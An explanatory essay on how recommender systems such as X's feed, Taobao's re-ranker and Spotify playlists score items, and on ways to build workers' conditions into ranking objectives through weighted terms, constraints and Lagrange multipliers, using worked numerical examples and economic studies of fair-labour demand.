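# Building Social Criteria such as Workers' Conditions into Recommender Objectives

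## What does a recommender system optimise, and which workers does it affect?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, usually without a search query. The items can be posts, songs, news stories, shirts, restaurants, job vacancies, or people offering their labour. There are far more items than anyone will look at, and most people look mainly at the top of the list, so the order matters a good deal to whoever provides each item.

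A recommender system orders items by a score, and its objective is the quantity its engineers built it to maximise. On a social network, that is mostly a blend of predicted clicks, likes and replies; in a shop, it is closer to sales or profit. None of these objectives has a separate term for the wage of the person who sewed a shirt. Such a term would be a social criterion, a standard that concerns people other than the user and the platform's owners. Platforms could in principle add one to the formula, but working out where it would go and which workers it would affect requires knowing the current formula.

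*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) takes the term "stakeholder" from value-sensitive design, a tradition of software research, and applies it to everyone whom design choices affect: users, content producers, platforms and non-users. A warehouse worker who packs a shopping app's orders may never open the app, but is still a stakeholder in how it ranks products.

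### The pipeline

Large platforms rank items in stages, mainly because a model accurate enough to assess each item well is too slow to run on millions of them every time somebody opens an app. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then uses a quick, rough search to cut the rest to a manageable set. Scoring gives each item in that set a number, and re-ranking finally reorders the scored list to give it some wanted property, such as variety.

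X, formerly Twitter, provides the best public view of such a pipeline because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the notes to that code (X, 2026), candidate posts come from two sources. Thunder holds recent posts from accounts the user follows, while Phoenix searches posts from all other accounts. In Phoenix, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system selects the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. A larger model scores the remaining posts, the software keeps those with the highest scores, and a final filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts.

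So X does part of its moderation at the end, and this doesn't always mean removing a post. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes labels that leave a post visible to the author's followers but stop the system from recommending it to anyone else.

If the rough search drops an item, that item never gets a score. A criterion added at the re-ranking stage can therefore raise only items that the earlier stages selected under their own objectives.

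### One post, scored

A platform cannot directly observe whether a post was worth somebody's time, so it measures engagement, which is user behaviour such as clicks, likes and viewing time, and takes that as a sign of value. Engagement is therefore a proxy metric, something measurable that stands in for what the designer cares about, and the two can differ. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) covers research on one example, X's feed and the posts people hate. Engagement is harder to replace than to criticise. If social media recommenders should not optimise for engagement, Stray and colleagues ask, "then what should they optimize for?" The question needs an answer because this kind of software cannot run without some metric.

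The usual way to turn engagement into a ranking is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

A weight sets how much one term counts. The May 2026 version of X's model predicts fifteen actions for each pairing of viewer and post. Eleven are broadly welcome, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, following the author and lingering on the post. The other four are unwelcome: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. These carry negative weights, which push the post down.

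Suppose a bicycle courier posts about what a shift paid, and X's software scores the post for one viewer. The weights below come from Antipov's list of those X published in August 2026. The probabilities are invented, and the sum omits the remaining actions for brevity.

| Predicted action | Weight | Invented probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.06 | +0.0300 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | +0.0500 |
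| Repost | 1 | 0.008 | +0.0080 |
| Share by copied link | 20 | 0.002 | +0.0400 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.0432 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00005 | −0.0117 |
| **Score** | | | **0.0731** |

A score of 0.0731 places the post high only if the other candidates score less. Doubling the chance of a like adds 0.03, while raising the chance of "not interested" from one in a thousand to two in a thousand subtracts 0.0432, more than half the total. The post is about whether the courier was decently paid for that Friday, but no row in the table depends on it.

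Readers misread the large negative weights as soon as X published them. A report has a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, so one report seems to cancel 468 likes, and Social Media Today wrote of points "per action". X's developers added a correction on August 14, which Antipov recounts. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will take the action, not the number of other people who have taken it. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so with a small weight it would barely affect the score.

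X then adjusts the summed score. It multiplies the score by 0.75 when the viewer does not follow the author, which would lower the courier's post to 0.0548, and reduces it further when the same author already has posts higher in the feed. A separate re-ranker then moves similar posts apart. X also boosts new authors. In the August settings, this boost had a limit of 1,000 followers, covered posts less than a day old, and aimed for about the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. X therefore already departs from predicted engagement to add variety and give new authors exposure. This is a modest precedent for social criteria, because a platform has clear commercial reasons to want both, but it shows that engineers can and do include other considerations in a ranking formula.

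Outsiders could not do this arithmetic for X's current feed until X published the weights on August 13, 2026. X had released the feed's code on January 20, after its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) records. That release left out the weights, and the researchers in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) thought it contained too little to explain how the site works. In the notes to the May version, the formula still has symbols in place of the numbers. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting the news site TechCrunch, confirms that the August code includes the weighting parameters for each signal, and X's head of product told TechCrunch that people can run the ranker outside the company.

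The weights change, however. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, written about an earlier release in 2023, had already warned that platforms adjust them often. By early December 2026, Mick, an outside reader of the code, listed the weights in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". Mick also found that one switch in the ranking is missing from the public code, and could only guess whether X had turned it on. The August figures show how the sum works, but they are a poor guide to what any given feed contains today.

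### Sales and margin

Shops have an advantage in that a purchase is closer to what the owner wants than a like is. Direct optimisation for profit is best developed in online shopping, according to Stray and colleagues. It is based on expected profit, which is the predicted chance of a purchase multiplied by the margin on it. In another example with invented numbers, a shopper has a 5% chance of buying a jacket that earns the shop $6, and a 4% chance of buying one that earns it $10. The expected profits are $0.30 and $0.40, so the recommender puts the second jacket on top, although the shopper is more likely to buy the other one.

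In practice shops often mix several goals. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Re-ranking Model for List-level Multi-objective Optimization at Taobao*, describe the last stage of the pipeline at Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform that belongs to Alibaba. Their system looks for the list of products that makes this sum as large as possible:

α × click value + β × conversion value + γ × GMV value

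A conversion is a purchase. GMV, or gross merchandise volume, is the total price of the goods sold, before costs are subtracted. Unlike X's score, the sum is calculated for a whole list. The value of each product depends on the products above it, since shoppers judge an item partly by those around it. In their experiment, the engineers set α to 5 and β and γ to 1. According to the paper, staff have to choose these weights by hand and adjust them to the setting and to business goals.

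The engineers then ran the system for two weeks on live traffic in Baiyibutie, a mini-app within Taobao. Compared with the model it was to replace, it raised clicks by 4.13% and total sales value (GMV) by 8.10%. The number of orders hardly changed. The older model had raised it by 8.31% over a simpler formula, and the new one raised it by 8.35%. Nearly all of the extra sales value must therefore have come from more expensive orders, not from more orders.

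*StoBasket* (Heng, 2026) proposes a checkout recommender system that optimises profit itself. Its objective is expected contribution margin, which is revenue minus the variable cost of the products and the cost of making the offer. Heng works at a vendor, Tote AI, and has tested the method in simulations on five public sets of shopping data, not in a shop.

In Heng's running example, a shopper's basket contains ordinary burger patties, which earn the shop $1.50. Premium patties would earn $3.00, but they would replace the ordinary ones, so the swap gains only the difference of $1.50. With a 50% chance of acceptance and a cost of $0.10 to show the offer, the suggestion is worth 0.5 × $1.50 − $0.10 = $0.65. Cheddar replaces nothing, so it counts at its full margin of $1.20. With a 10% chance of purchase and a cost of $0.05 to show the offer, it is worth $0.07. The system values the two offers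 together because a shopper who takes the premium patties is more likely to take the cheese. Limits on stock and on the number of offers are constraints, so the ranking must satisfy them even if that lowers the margin.

On data from Instacart, a grocery delivery company, the best possible offers would earn only about $0.47 more per basket. A cruder rule that ranks products by popularity times margin missed up to 11% of the attainable gain at ordinary display costs. The shoppers are simulated, so these figures measure how well the method does within Heng's model of shoppers, and results in a real shop might differ.

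In Heng's accounts, the cost of making an offer includes screen space, the shopper's attention and "associate time", meaning minutes of work by shop staff. Associate time is the one item that bears directly on workers, and the objective treats it as an expense. The wages of the people who made the patties also count as an expense, but indirectly, as part of the product cost.

### Where workers come in

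Some workers make or deliver what the system recommends. For example, Taobao's software ranks the shirts that a machinist in a garment factory sews, and the machinist's hours depend indirectly on how many sell. Musicians and writers are also in this group. Stray and colleagues mention the fair allocation of attention to artists on streaming services, and Social Media Today mentions X's scheme for sharing revenue with creators, so some authors earn income from their place in the feed. These workers compete for exposure, the share of users' attention that an item, seller or worker receives from the ranking.

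A platform typically knows a great deal about the product but little about these workers. The Taobao model uses information about the item, the user, the position in the list and the scores from earlier stages. Heng lists product attributes, prices, margins, stock, and the store or region. Neither includes workers' pay or hours. A marketplace will normally also have the seller's identity and a history of returns and complaints, but the seller may be a trader several steps away from the factory, and the marketplace has no ordinary business reason to hold the factory's payroll. Creators whom a platform pays directly are a partial exception, because the platform knows what it pays them, though not necessarily how many hours they spent on a song.

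Other workers are themselves the items being recommended. A freelance marketplace ranks translators or programmers for a client, and a delivery or ride-hailing platform chooses which courier or driver to offer a job. Software that sends the nearest courier is strictly dispatch, not recommendation, but it works in much the same way, by scoring each possible match and choosing the best. A delivery company knows what it paid a courier and, while the app is on, can usually log the courier's location, the jobs offered, accepted and refused, the time each job took and the customer's rating. It does not usually know what the courier spent on fuel, repairs and insurance, or how many hours they worked for a rival app, so even the company with the best data can only estimate hourly earnings after costs.

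The same courier can be in both positions, delivering what a restaurant list recommends to customers and being ranked by the software that assigns deliveries. Changing the restaurant list to favour places that treat couriers well would not, by itself, change how the deliveries are shared among couriers.

Job seekers are users in the ordinary sense. A job board may show a nurse ten vacancies out of several thousand, and the order affects which ones the nurse applies for. Stray and colleagues warn that systems for promoting job openings may discriminate if they ignore how the openings are spread across legally protected groups. This concern is about who sees a job rather than how good the job is. The board holds the seeker's profile or CV, searches, clicks and applications, as well as the text of the vacancy and the advertised pay, if the employer gave any. It usually has no record of who got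 the job, what it really paid, or whether the person left within a month, because it depends on the employer or the new employee to report back.

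## Do engagement and profit already reflect how workers are treated?

The formulas in the previous section have no term for wages, but they could still reflect them. Suppose shoppers avoid clothes from factories that mistreat workers. Those clothes sell less, so the shop's software predicts fewer purchases and ranks them lower, without anyone writing a rule about factories. Workers can have a similar effect. Poorly paid couriers quit, replacing them costs the platform money, and customers tire of late deliveries. If all this works, expected profit already includes the treatment of workers, weighted by what people actually give up for it. A separate term would count the same concern twice, and someone at the platform would have to choose its weight, without obviously knowing better than the shoppers and couriers.

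This argument is partly right. How far it holds depends on how strongly buyers and workers react to how workers are treated, and on whether those reactions change the metric that the recommender maximises.

### Buyers

The best evidence on buyers is about coffee. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports two experiments in 26 stores of an American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and a premium, which for coffee was then 20 cents a pound above the market price. In one experiment, the stores sold two Fair Trade coffees from self-service bins. For four weeks, half the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins, while the other half used a placebo label of the same size and colour with only the supplier's brand name. Then the stores swapped. The placebo controlled for the attention any new label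 might attract, and the swap let the researchers compare each store with itself. Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher under the Fair Trade label.

In the second experiment, the stores raised the price of both coffees by $1 a pound, with a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee hardly changed when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99. Sales of the cheaper one fell by more than 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, and many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only other coffee still at $10.99. In ordinary promotions, a 1% change in price changed sales of either coffee by roughly 4%, so buyers of the more expensive coffee responded much less than usual to this increase. The estimate of their response is imprecise, however, and for each 1% increase in price, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.5% in sales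 to a rise of about 2%.

These shoppers were not typical. The chain was fairly expensive and supported social causes, and 90% of the shoppers surveyed there could say what the label meant, while a 2007 marketing study found that only 23% of American consumers recognised it. The recession, however, may have weakened the response to the label by making people more careful with money. Total sales of coffee from the bins matter more for a shop's profit, and they rose by only 1.6% under the label, which could be chance. If the label mainly led customers to switch coffees, a shop with the same margin on every coffee would gain little from promoting the fairer one.

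Tests with clothes give less consistent results. Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015), in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?*, placed signs about fair working conditions in some of 111 Banana Republic outlet stores. The signs raised sales of a $130 linen suit by about 14% relative to stores without them (90% confidence interval 2% to 26%), but had no detectable effect on sales of $18 yoga trousers or $12 T-shirts. This was a hard test because outlet shoppers want bargains and the company was making the claim about itself. Still, an uncertain gain for one of three products is weak support for the market argument.

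The closest thing to an online test is *Consumer Demand for Fair Labor Standards*, in which Hiscox, Broukhim and colleagues sold polo shirts on eBay in 42 pairs of simultaneous auctions. One listing in each pair mentioned that the factory had certification under SA8000, a standard for pay, safety and the right to organise. The average winning bid was $11.86 for the labelled shirts and $10.86 for the others, a difference of 9%. The average premium within pairs was much higher, at 45%, because a few dollars make a large percentage when bids are low. Suppose one labelled shirt sells for $4 and its unlabelled pair for $2, while another labelled shirt sells for $18 and its pair for $20. The premiums are 100% and −10%, which average 45%, although the seller has taken $22 for each kind. The 9% is more relevant to a recommender that maximises sales value, because it compares the money taken. The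 labelled shirt sold for more in only 52% of the pairs.

An earlier test by Hiscox and Smyth (2006), in *Is There Consumer Demand for Improved Labor Standards?*, found that a fair-labour label raised sales in a New York store by around 10%. In later papers, Hiscox concedes that the test's design could not separate the label's effect from other changes over time.

None of these experiments involved a delivery app. Smith, Goods and colleagues (2021) studied that case in *Consumer 'app-etite' for workers' rights in the Australian 'gig' economy*, using a choice experiment, in which people choose between hypothetical offers. They concluded that what consumers would pay was unlikely to bring a lasting improvement in couriers' conditions. People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, so real payments would probably fall further short.

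### What buyers cannot see

In the coffee experiment, both coffees were Fair Trade throughout, and nothing about the farmers changed when the stores swapped labels. Sales rose when shoppers could see that the coffee was Fair Trade and fell back when they could not, so sales in the placebo weeks did not include the extra demand that the label produced.

Economists classify product attributes by when a buyer can check them. A shopper can check search attributes, such as colour or price, before buying, and experience attributes, such as taste, afterwards. A buyer can never directly check a credence attribute, such as the pay of the machinist who sewed a shirt, even by using the product. Hainmueller and colleagues explain that a trustworthy label in effect turns a credence attribute into a search attribute. Without one, a factory that pays well has higher costs but can't prove to shoppers that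 it pays well, and a cheaper rival can make the same claims without paying higher wages.

Ranking by profit can therefore favor products whose makers are paid less. The jacket in the previous section had a 5% chance of selling at a margin of $6, for an expected profit of $0.30. If the supplier cuts wages by $1 a jacket and passes the saving to the shop, the expected profit rises to $0.35 and the jacket moves up the list. Now suppose a similar jacket from a better employer has a label that works as well as the one for coffee did. Its chance of selling rises by a tenth to 5.5%, but at a $6 margin its expected profit is $0.33, so it still ranks below the jacket with the wage cut. In this example, shoppers' concern would outweigh a wage cut of up to $0.60 a jacket, but only if the better employer's jacket is labeled.

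Even a well-informed shopper who cares about workers has a reason not to pay more for their sake, because one purchase barely affects anyone's wages. A person might be glad for everybody to pay 5% more and still not want to do it alone. Part of the problem is also an externality, a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that the price leaves out. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to recommender systems, with the example of driving directions that send traffic through a quiet neighbourhood, where residents have to put up with it whether or not they use the app.

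Not everything bad about a job is an externality in the strict sense. If a public hospital treats a courier who crashed while hurrying, taxpayers bear part of the cost of fast delivery, which fits the definition. A low wage doesn't fit, because the courier is a party to the bargain and agreed to it, perhaps for lack of a better option. Economists would usually call this a matter of bargaining power. The distinction makes little difference to the recommender's objective, since neither the hospital bill nor the courier's weak bargaining position changes the predicted margin on a pizza.

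### Workers who leave

Workers know their own pay, so they do not need a label. Whether their departures put pressure on a platform depends on a simple comparison. Let *w* be the monthly cost of treating one worker better, *d* the resulting fall in the chance that the worker leaves that month, and *r* the cost of a replacement. Better treatment pays for itself when

*r* × *d* > *w*

Suppose paying each worker an extra $50 a month cuts the monthly departure rate from 12% to 8%. Then *d* is 0.04, and the platform breaks even if a replacement costs $1,250. Losing a translator whom clients ask for by name could easily cost a freelance marketplace more than that. But if a platform can sign up a new courier in an afternoon for $200, it spends the extra $50 a month to save $8.

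A surplus of labour reduces both numbers on the left. *r* falls because the platform can easily replace anyone who leaves, and *d* falls because people with few other job options stay even when they are treated badly. Turnover therefore gives a platform the most reason to treat workers well when they are scarce, skilled and able to go elsewhere, and these are generally not the workers who most need the help.

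*Entry Motivations Shape Preferences for Social Protection Among Platform Workers* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 777 taxi, delivery and cleaning workers in Germany, Italy and Poland. On average, they would give up 3.7% of their earnings for sick pay and 4.6% for paid leave. Those who took up platform work under economic pressure would give up 5.3% and 5.6%, and those drawn by its flexibility 3.1% and 4.2%. The workers under pressure presumably find it hardest to leave, so departures would be a poor guide to how much they want these benefits.

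If a platform can provide sick pay for less than 3.7% of earnings, it could offer sick pay, lower the rate per job slightly and leave the average worker better off. In principle, the profit motive could lead a platform to do this without a social criterion, but a platform with a queue of applicants can also save the money by offering no sick pay.

For profit to reflect turnover, the company that runs the recommender also has to bear some of the cost. When a machinist quits, the factory pays for the replacement, and a marketplace like Taobao is affected only if orders arrive late or prices rise. A job board may even benefit when a nurse leaves a bad job after a month, because the nurse's new search adds engagement and the employer may pay to advertise again.

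Even when the platform bears the cost, its ranking may not account for it. Heng's profit formula, for example, covers only the offers in front of one shopper. If a worker resigns three months later, the cost of replacing them comes out of the recruitment budget. Managers could notice the connection and add turnover to the formula, but the market argument was that no such extra term would be needed.

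### Clicks as evidence of value

On platforms that maximise engagement, the signal is weaker still, because a click is poor evidence even of what the user wants. People click on things to find out what they are, reply because they are angry, and watch videos they later regret. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) therefore treats value as a hidden variable, *V*, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. The platform estimates the probability that *V* is 1 from a combination of clicks, replies, viewing time and other behaviour.

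For this the platform needs at least one behaviour whose meaning it already knows, which the researchers call an anchor. For Twitter notifications, they chose the "See less often" button, assuming that no one presses it on a notification they value. The simplest version of the method can be shown with invented numbers. Suppose users click on 2% of the notifications they reject with the button, and on 3% of all notifications. The method takes 2% as the click rate for every notification where *V* is 0. If *V* is 1 for half of all notifications, users must click on 4% of those, because the average of 2% and 4% is 3%. Two-thirds of clicks are then on notifications the user values, so a click raises the probability that *V* is 1 from 0.5 to about 0.67.

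The real calculation is harder because people often open a notification before they reject it, which makes clicks look like a sign of dislike. When Milli and colleagues did not account for this habit in their model, a click lowered the estimated probability of value from 0.5 to 0.316. When they did, a click raised it to 0.652, a reply to 0.932 and a pause of more than twelve seconds to 0.948. The order is plausible, and the platform does not have to choose a weight for each action by hand. But the high figure for replies should be treated with caution, because a user who enjoys arguing may reply in anger and never press "See less often", and the model would treat those replies as signs of value.

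A platform could not use the same method to infer from users' behaviour how workers are treated. *V* gets its meaning from the anchor, which is one person's verdict on what that person was shown. A shopper who is delighted with a cheap shirt will not reject it because of factory conditions they know nothing about. Their clicks can carry information about those conditions only through things they can see, such as the price or a label, and collecting more clicks does not solve this. If the shopper does know and care, *V* will include that concern, but the value still depends on the shopper, so someone who feels strongly about couriers and someone who never thinks about them would give the same courier's pay different values.

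A delivery platform has an advantage because couriers use its software too, so it could look for an anchor in their behaviour, such as a report that a job was unsafe. Accepting a job would be a bad anchor for much the same reason that a click is, since a courier who needs rent money may accept nearly anything.

### When an objective leaves something out

The objective thus reflects workers' treatment only partly, through buyers and departing workers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves what can happen to the things an objective leaves out. In the paper's model, the world has several attributes that people care about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. A person gives a machine an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the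 machine keeps changing the world to score higher on that objective.

Their first theorem is that every omitted attribute ends at its floor if this process settles down. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts, and score higher, so the process would not have settled yet.

For example, suppose a company divides 10 units of spending between its workers (*y*) and everything else (*x*). The true value is √*x* + √*y*, so each further unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The objective contains only √*x*.

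| *x* | *y* (workers) | Objective: √*x* | True value: √*x* + √*y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The best split is (5, 5), with a value of 4.47. A machine that maximises √*x* ends at (10, 0), with a value of 3.16. If it starts from (1, 9), the first steps raise the true value, and someone who watched only those steps would conclude that the objective was working. Most of the damage comes at the end, when taking the last unit from workers raises the objective by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

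Suppose market pressure, through the reactions of buyers and workers, gives *y* a third of its proper weight, so that the company in effect maximises √*x* + ⅓√*y*. The company then chooses (9, 1), with a value of 4.00. This recovers almost two-thirds of the loss, because the first units spent on workers do the most good. Weak market pressure can therefore help considerably, although it still leaves workers with 1 unit when the best split would give them 5.

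In the example the loss cannot exceed 1.31, because *y* stops at zero. The second theorem gives conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the true value below any given level. One condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough to make things terrible before it reaches its floor. The other is compactness, which here means that, for any chosen level of value, no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the world remains both possible and at least that good. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this if value and resource use are each sums over the attributes and every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

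Real platforms meet some of these conditions. Their objectives omit workers' treatment, and at a delivery company that sets couriers' pay, wages compete directly with profit, because each extra dollar paid to couriers reduces profit by a dollar, less any savings from lower turnover. The competition is less direct on a shopping platform such as Taobao, whose recommender does not set a machinist's wage. It can only affect that wage slowly, by giving more exposure to sellers with lower costs until other sellers copy them. On a job board the conflict may be slight, because a well-paid vacancy can earn the board as much as a badly paid one.

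No platform optimises as completely as the machine in the theorem. A recommender chooses among items that already exist, engineers keep changing the weights, and people notice and complain. Also, *y* rarely falls to zero, because workers eventually quit and the law sets minimum pay and safety standards where it applies and is enforced. For real platforms, the first theorem is therefore best read as predicting the direction of pressure, towards the lowest treatment that law and the labour market allow. The catastrophic second result would need much more control over workers' lives than a ranking gives.

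Optimising less completely would help, as stopping at (9, 1) does in the table. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on limiting how hard a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other remedies work within their model. The machine can hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, or people can regularly revise the objective so that it covers what currently matters most. The second remedy also requires that the machine not waste resources or move too fast for the people revising its objective.

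Revising the objective can go wrong if the new term rewards a means to the goal instead of the goal itself. A platform might add a reward for keeping couriers, on the theory that well-treated people stay. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical example in which even a small reward for a step toward a goal makes the software stop at that step permanently. A platform could similarly keep its couriers without treating them well, by lending them money for their bikes and making the debt hard to repay. Someone would have to look at the couriers' conditions directly to find out whether this was happening.

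## How can a social criterion be written into a ranking formula?

Suppose every product in a shop had a labour score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for better pay and conditions among the people who made it. Producing a trustworthy score is a separate problem, but even with a perfect one, the shop would have to decide how to use it. An example with three jackets and invented numbers shows how much that decision matters.

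| Jacket | Chance of purchase | Margin | Expected profit | Labour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | $8 | $0.80 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.08 | $9 | $0.72 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.12 | $5 | $0.60 | 0.6 |

A recommender that maximises purchases ranks the jackets C, A, B, and one that maximises expected profit ranks them A, B, C. Neither puts B first, although the workers who make it have the best conditions.

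### Five ways to use the score

The shop's engineers can add the labour score to the formula as a weighted term. They can constrain the average score of the products shoppers see, either in each list or over a longer period. They can guarantee every seller a minimum level of exposure, or exclude products whose score is too low. They can also keep the score out of the formula and use it to judge proposed changes to the software before launch.

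The table shows what the first four do in a shop that recommends one jacket to each visitor. A launch rule has no row because its effect depends on which changes the engineers propose.

| Rule | Jackets shown | Expected profit per display | Average labour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | A always | $0.80 | 0.20 |
| Labour score added with weight 0.2 | B always | $0.72 | 0.90 |
| Average labour score of at least 0.55 | A and B, half the time each | $0.76 | 0.55 |
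| At least a fifth of displays for each seller | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | $0.744 | 0.42 |
| No jacket with a score below 0.5 | B always | $0.72 | 0.90 |

### An extra term

With an extra term, the formula becomes:

score = expected profit + *w* × labour score

If the weight *w* is 0.2, A scores 0.84, B 0.90 and C 0.72, so the order is B, A, C. If *w* is 0.6, A scores 0.92, B 1.26 and C 0.96, so the order is B, C, A.

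The weight is the most expected profit the shop will give up to gain a full point of labour score. Profit is in dollars here, so a weight of 0.2 means up to 20 cents. Replacing A with B costs 8 cents and gains 0.7 of a point, so B overtakes A when the weight reaches 0.08 / 0.7, or about 0.114. C overtakes A at 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. Between those two values the order stays the same, even if an engineer doubles the weight from 0.2 to 0.4.

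C never overtakes B, because B is better on both counts. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other option is at least as good on every count and better on one. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such options, here A and B. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) notes that the winner of a weighted sum always lies on the frontier if all the weights are positive, because any option off the frontier scores lower than some option on it. So a weighted sum gives up profit only for a gain on the social criterion, but someone still has to choose the weight, which determines the point on the frontier.

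The closest thing to a test of such a term in a shop concerns carbon emissions. Vestrum, Bergh and Syrdal (2026), in *Trading Engagement for Sustainability*, used Amazon reviews of home, sports and electronics products. Three standard recommender models each picked 100 products for every user, and a re-ranking step then chose the top ten with this formula:

score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × carbon footprint

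Vestrum and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps and checked how high the list placed a product that the user later reviewed. Over much of the range, the average footprint fell while this accuracy barely changed, but then accuracy dropped sharply. Two of the models could typically cut the average footprint by 70% to 86% while losing at most 5% of their accuracy. Within the same limit, the third could cut it by more than 80% for home products but only 7.6% for electronics. They conclude that one value of λ is unlikely to suit every model and category.

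These large savings may not carry over to labour. A language model estimated most of the footprints, and no shopper saw the new lists. Part of the reduction may have come from recommending smaller products, such as a cable instead of a television, rather than cleaner versions of the same product. Such substitutions would not improve a labour score in the same way unless working conditions differ as much between types of product as emissions do.

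The formula also depends on how engineers scale the two quantities. Vestrum and colleagues rescaled each user's relevance scores to run from 0 to 1, which makes λ comparable across models. If the jacket shop did this with profit, a visitor whose three best products would earn 80, 79 and 78 cents would get the same scores (1, 0.5 and 0) as a visitor whose products would earn 80, 50 and 20 cents. If the same weight then moved each visitor's second product to the top, the shop would lose one cent on the first visitor and 30 cents on the second.

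Researchers often call a method a Pareto improvement when it beats its rivals on both counts, but it may still fall short of the frontier. *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) points out that some fairness studies never calculate how far their method is from the best possible result. The carbon curves, too, show only the best results from the λ values that Vestrum and colleagues tried, with 100 candidates per user.

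Stray and colleagues, in *What are you optimizing for?*, distinguish adding an extra term at training, when the criterion becomes part of what the model learns to maximise, from adding it at serving, when the software assembles a list for someone. A weight at serving is easier to inspect and change because the model doesn't need retraining.

### A required average

A weight sets how much profit the shop will give up for a higher labour score, whereas a constraint sets a minimum score and lets the lost profit vary. Suppose management requires an average labour score of at least 0.55 over a month, and the shop still shows one jacket at a time. Showing only jacket A gives a score of 0.2 and showing only B gives 0.9, so the most profitable way to comply is to show each half the time. Expected profit is then $0.76 per display, $0.04 less than from showing only A.

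The shadow price of a constraint is how much the objective falls when the shop tightens the constraint by one unit. Raising the requirement from 0.55 to 0.56 requires the shop to show B about 51.4% of the time, which lowers expected profit by $0.00114 per display. The shadow price is therefore $0.114 per full point, which equals the weight at which B overtakes A.

At a weight of 0.114, A and B both score about 0.823. The formula selects A at any lower weight and B at any higher one, so a mixture of the two can be the best choice only when they tie.

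Engineers use this correspondence to turn constraints into weights. They add the constraint to the objective, multiplied by a Lagrange multiplier, and search for the multiplier at which the ranking just meets the requirement, which is the shadow price. If management required an average of only 0.15, jacket A would meet it unaided and the multiplier would be zero. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) derives this rule for its own recommender, where the multiplier is zero if the ranking already satisfies the requirement, and otherwise the ranking meets the requirement exactly.

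A live system can adjust the multiplier as it goes. Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, describe such a method at Spotify, where the software builds a playlist one track at a time. Each candidate's score is its relevance plus the multiplier times its contribution to a second goal. After each choice, the software compares progress so far with the target, and raises the multiplier if it is behind or lowers it if it is ahead:

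new multiplier = starting multiplier × exp(−η × surplus so far)

Here η sets how strongly the multiplier reacts. In the jacket shop, suppose the multiplier starts at 0.10 and η is 0.5. At the first display, A scores 0.82 and B 0.81, so the visitor sees A. A's labour score is 0.35 below the required 0.55, so the multiplier rises to 0.119. B now leads by 0.827 to 0.824, and the next visitor sees B. Showing B cancels the shortfall, the multiplier returns to 0.10, and A appears again. The shop ends up showing each jacket half the time, although no one set that split.

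Moor and colleagues tested the method on about a million users, with 600,000 personalised playlists. The second goal was to raise the share of listening that went to a designated set of tracks, which the paper does not identify. Compared with playlists that had no such goal, a fixed weight raised this share by 3.60% and the moving multiplier raised it by 5.44%, without reducing total listening time. Users skipped 0.42% more tracks with the fixed weight and 0.16% more with the multiplier. The multiplier's advantage seems to come from timing, since the software places a few more designated tracks at the top of the playlist and then promotes them less once it is on track to meet the goal.

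In an offline test with Amazon data, Moor and colleagues also tried a simpler method that reorders a list after the model has scored it. This method could not reach high targets because the designated products were rare and a model trained only on relevance seldom selected them. A shop with few products from good employers could have the same problem.

### When weights and constraints give different results

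In the jacket shop, a fixed weight cannot produce the half-and-half result by itself. At exactly 0.114, every mixture of A and B scores the same, so the formula does not favor any of them. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* has a similar example, in which the frontier is a straight line and every point on it is optimal at one exceptional weight. The shop needs a further rule to divide the displays, such as the moving multiplier.

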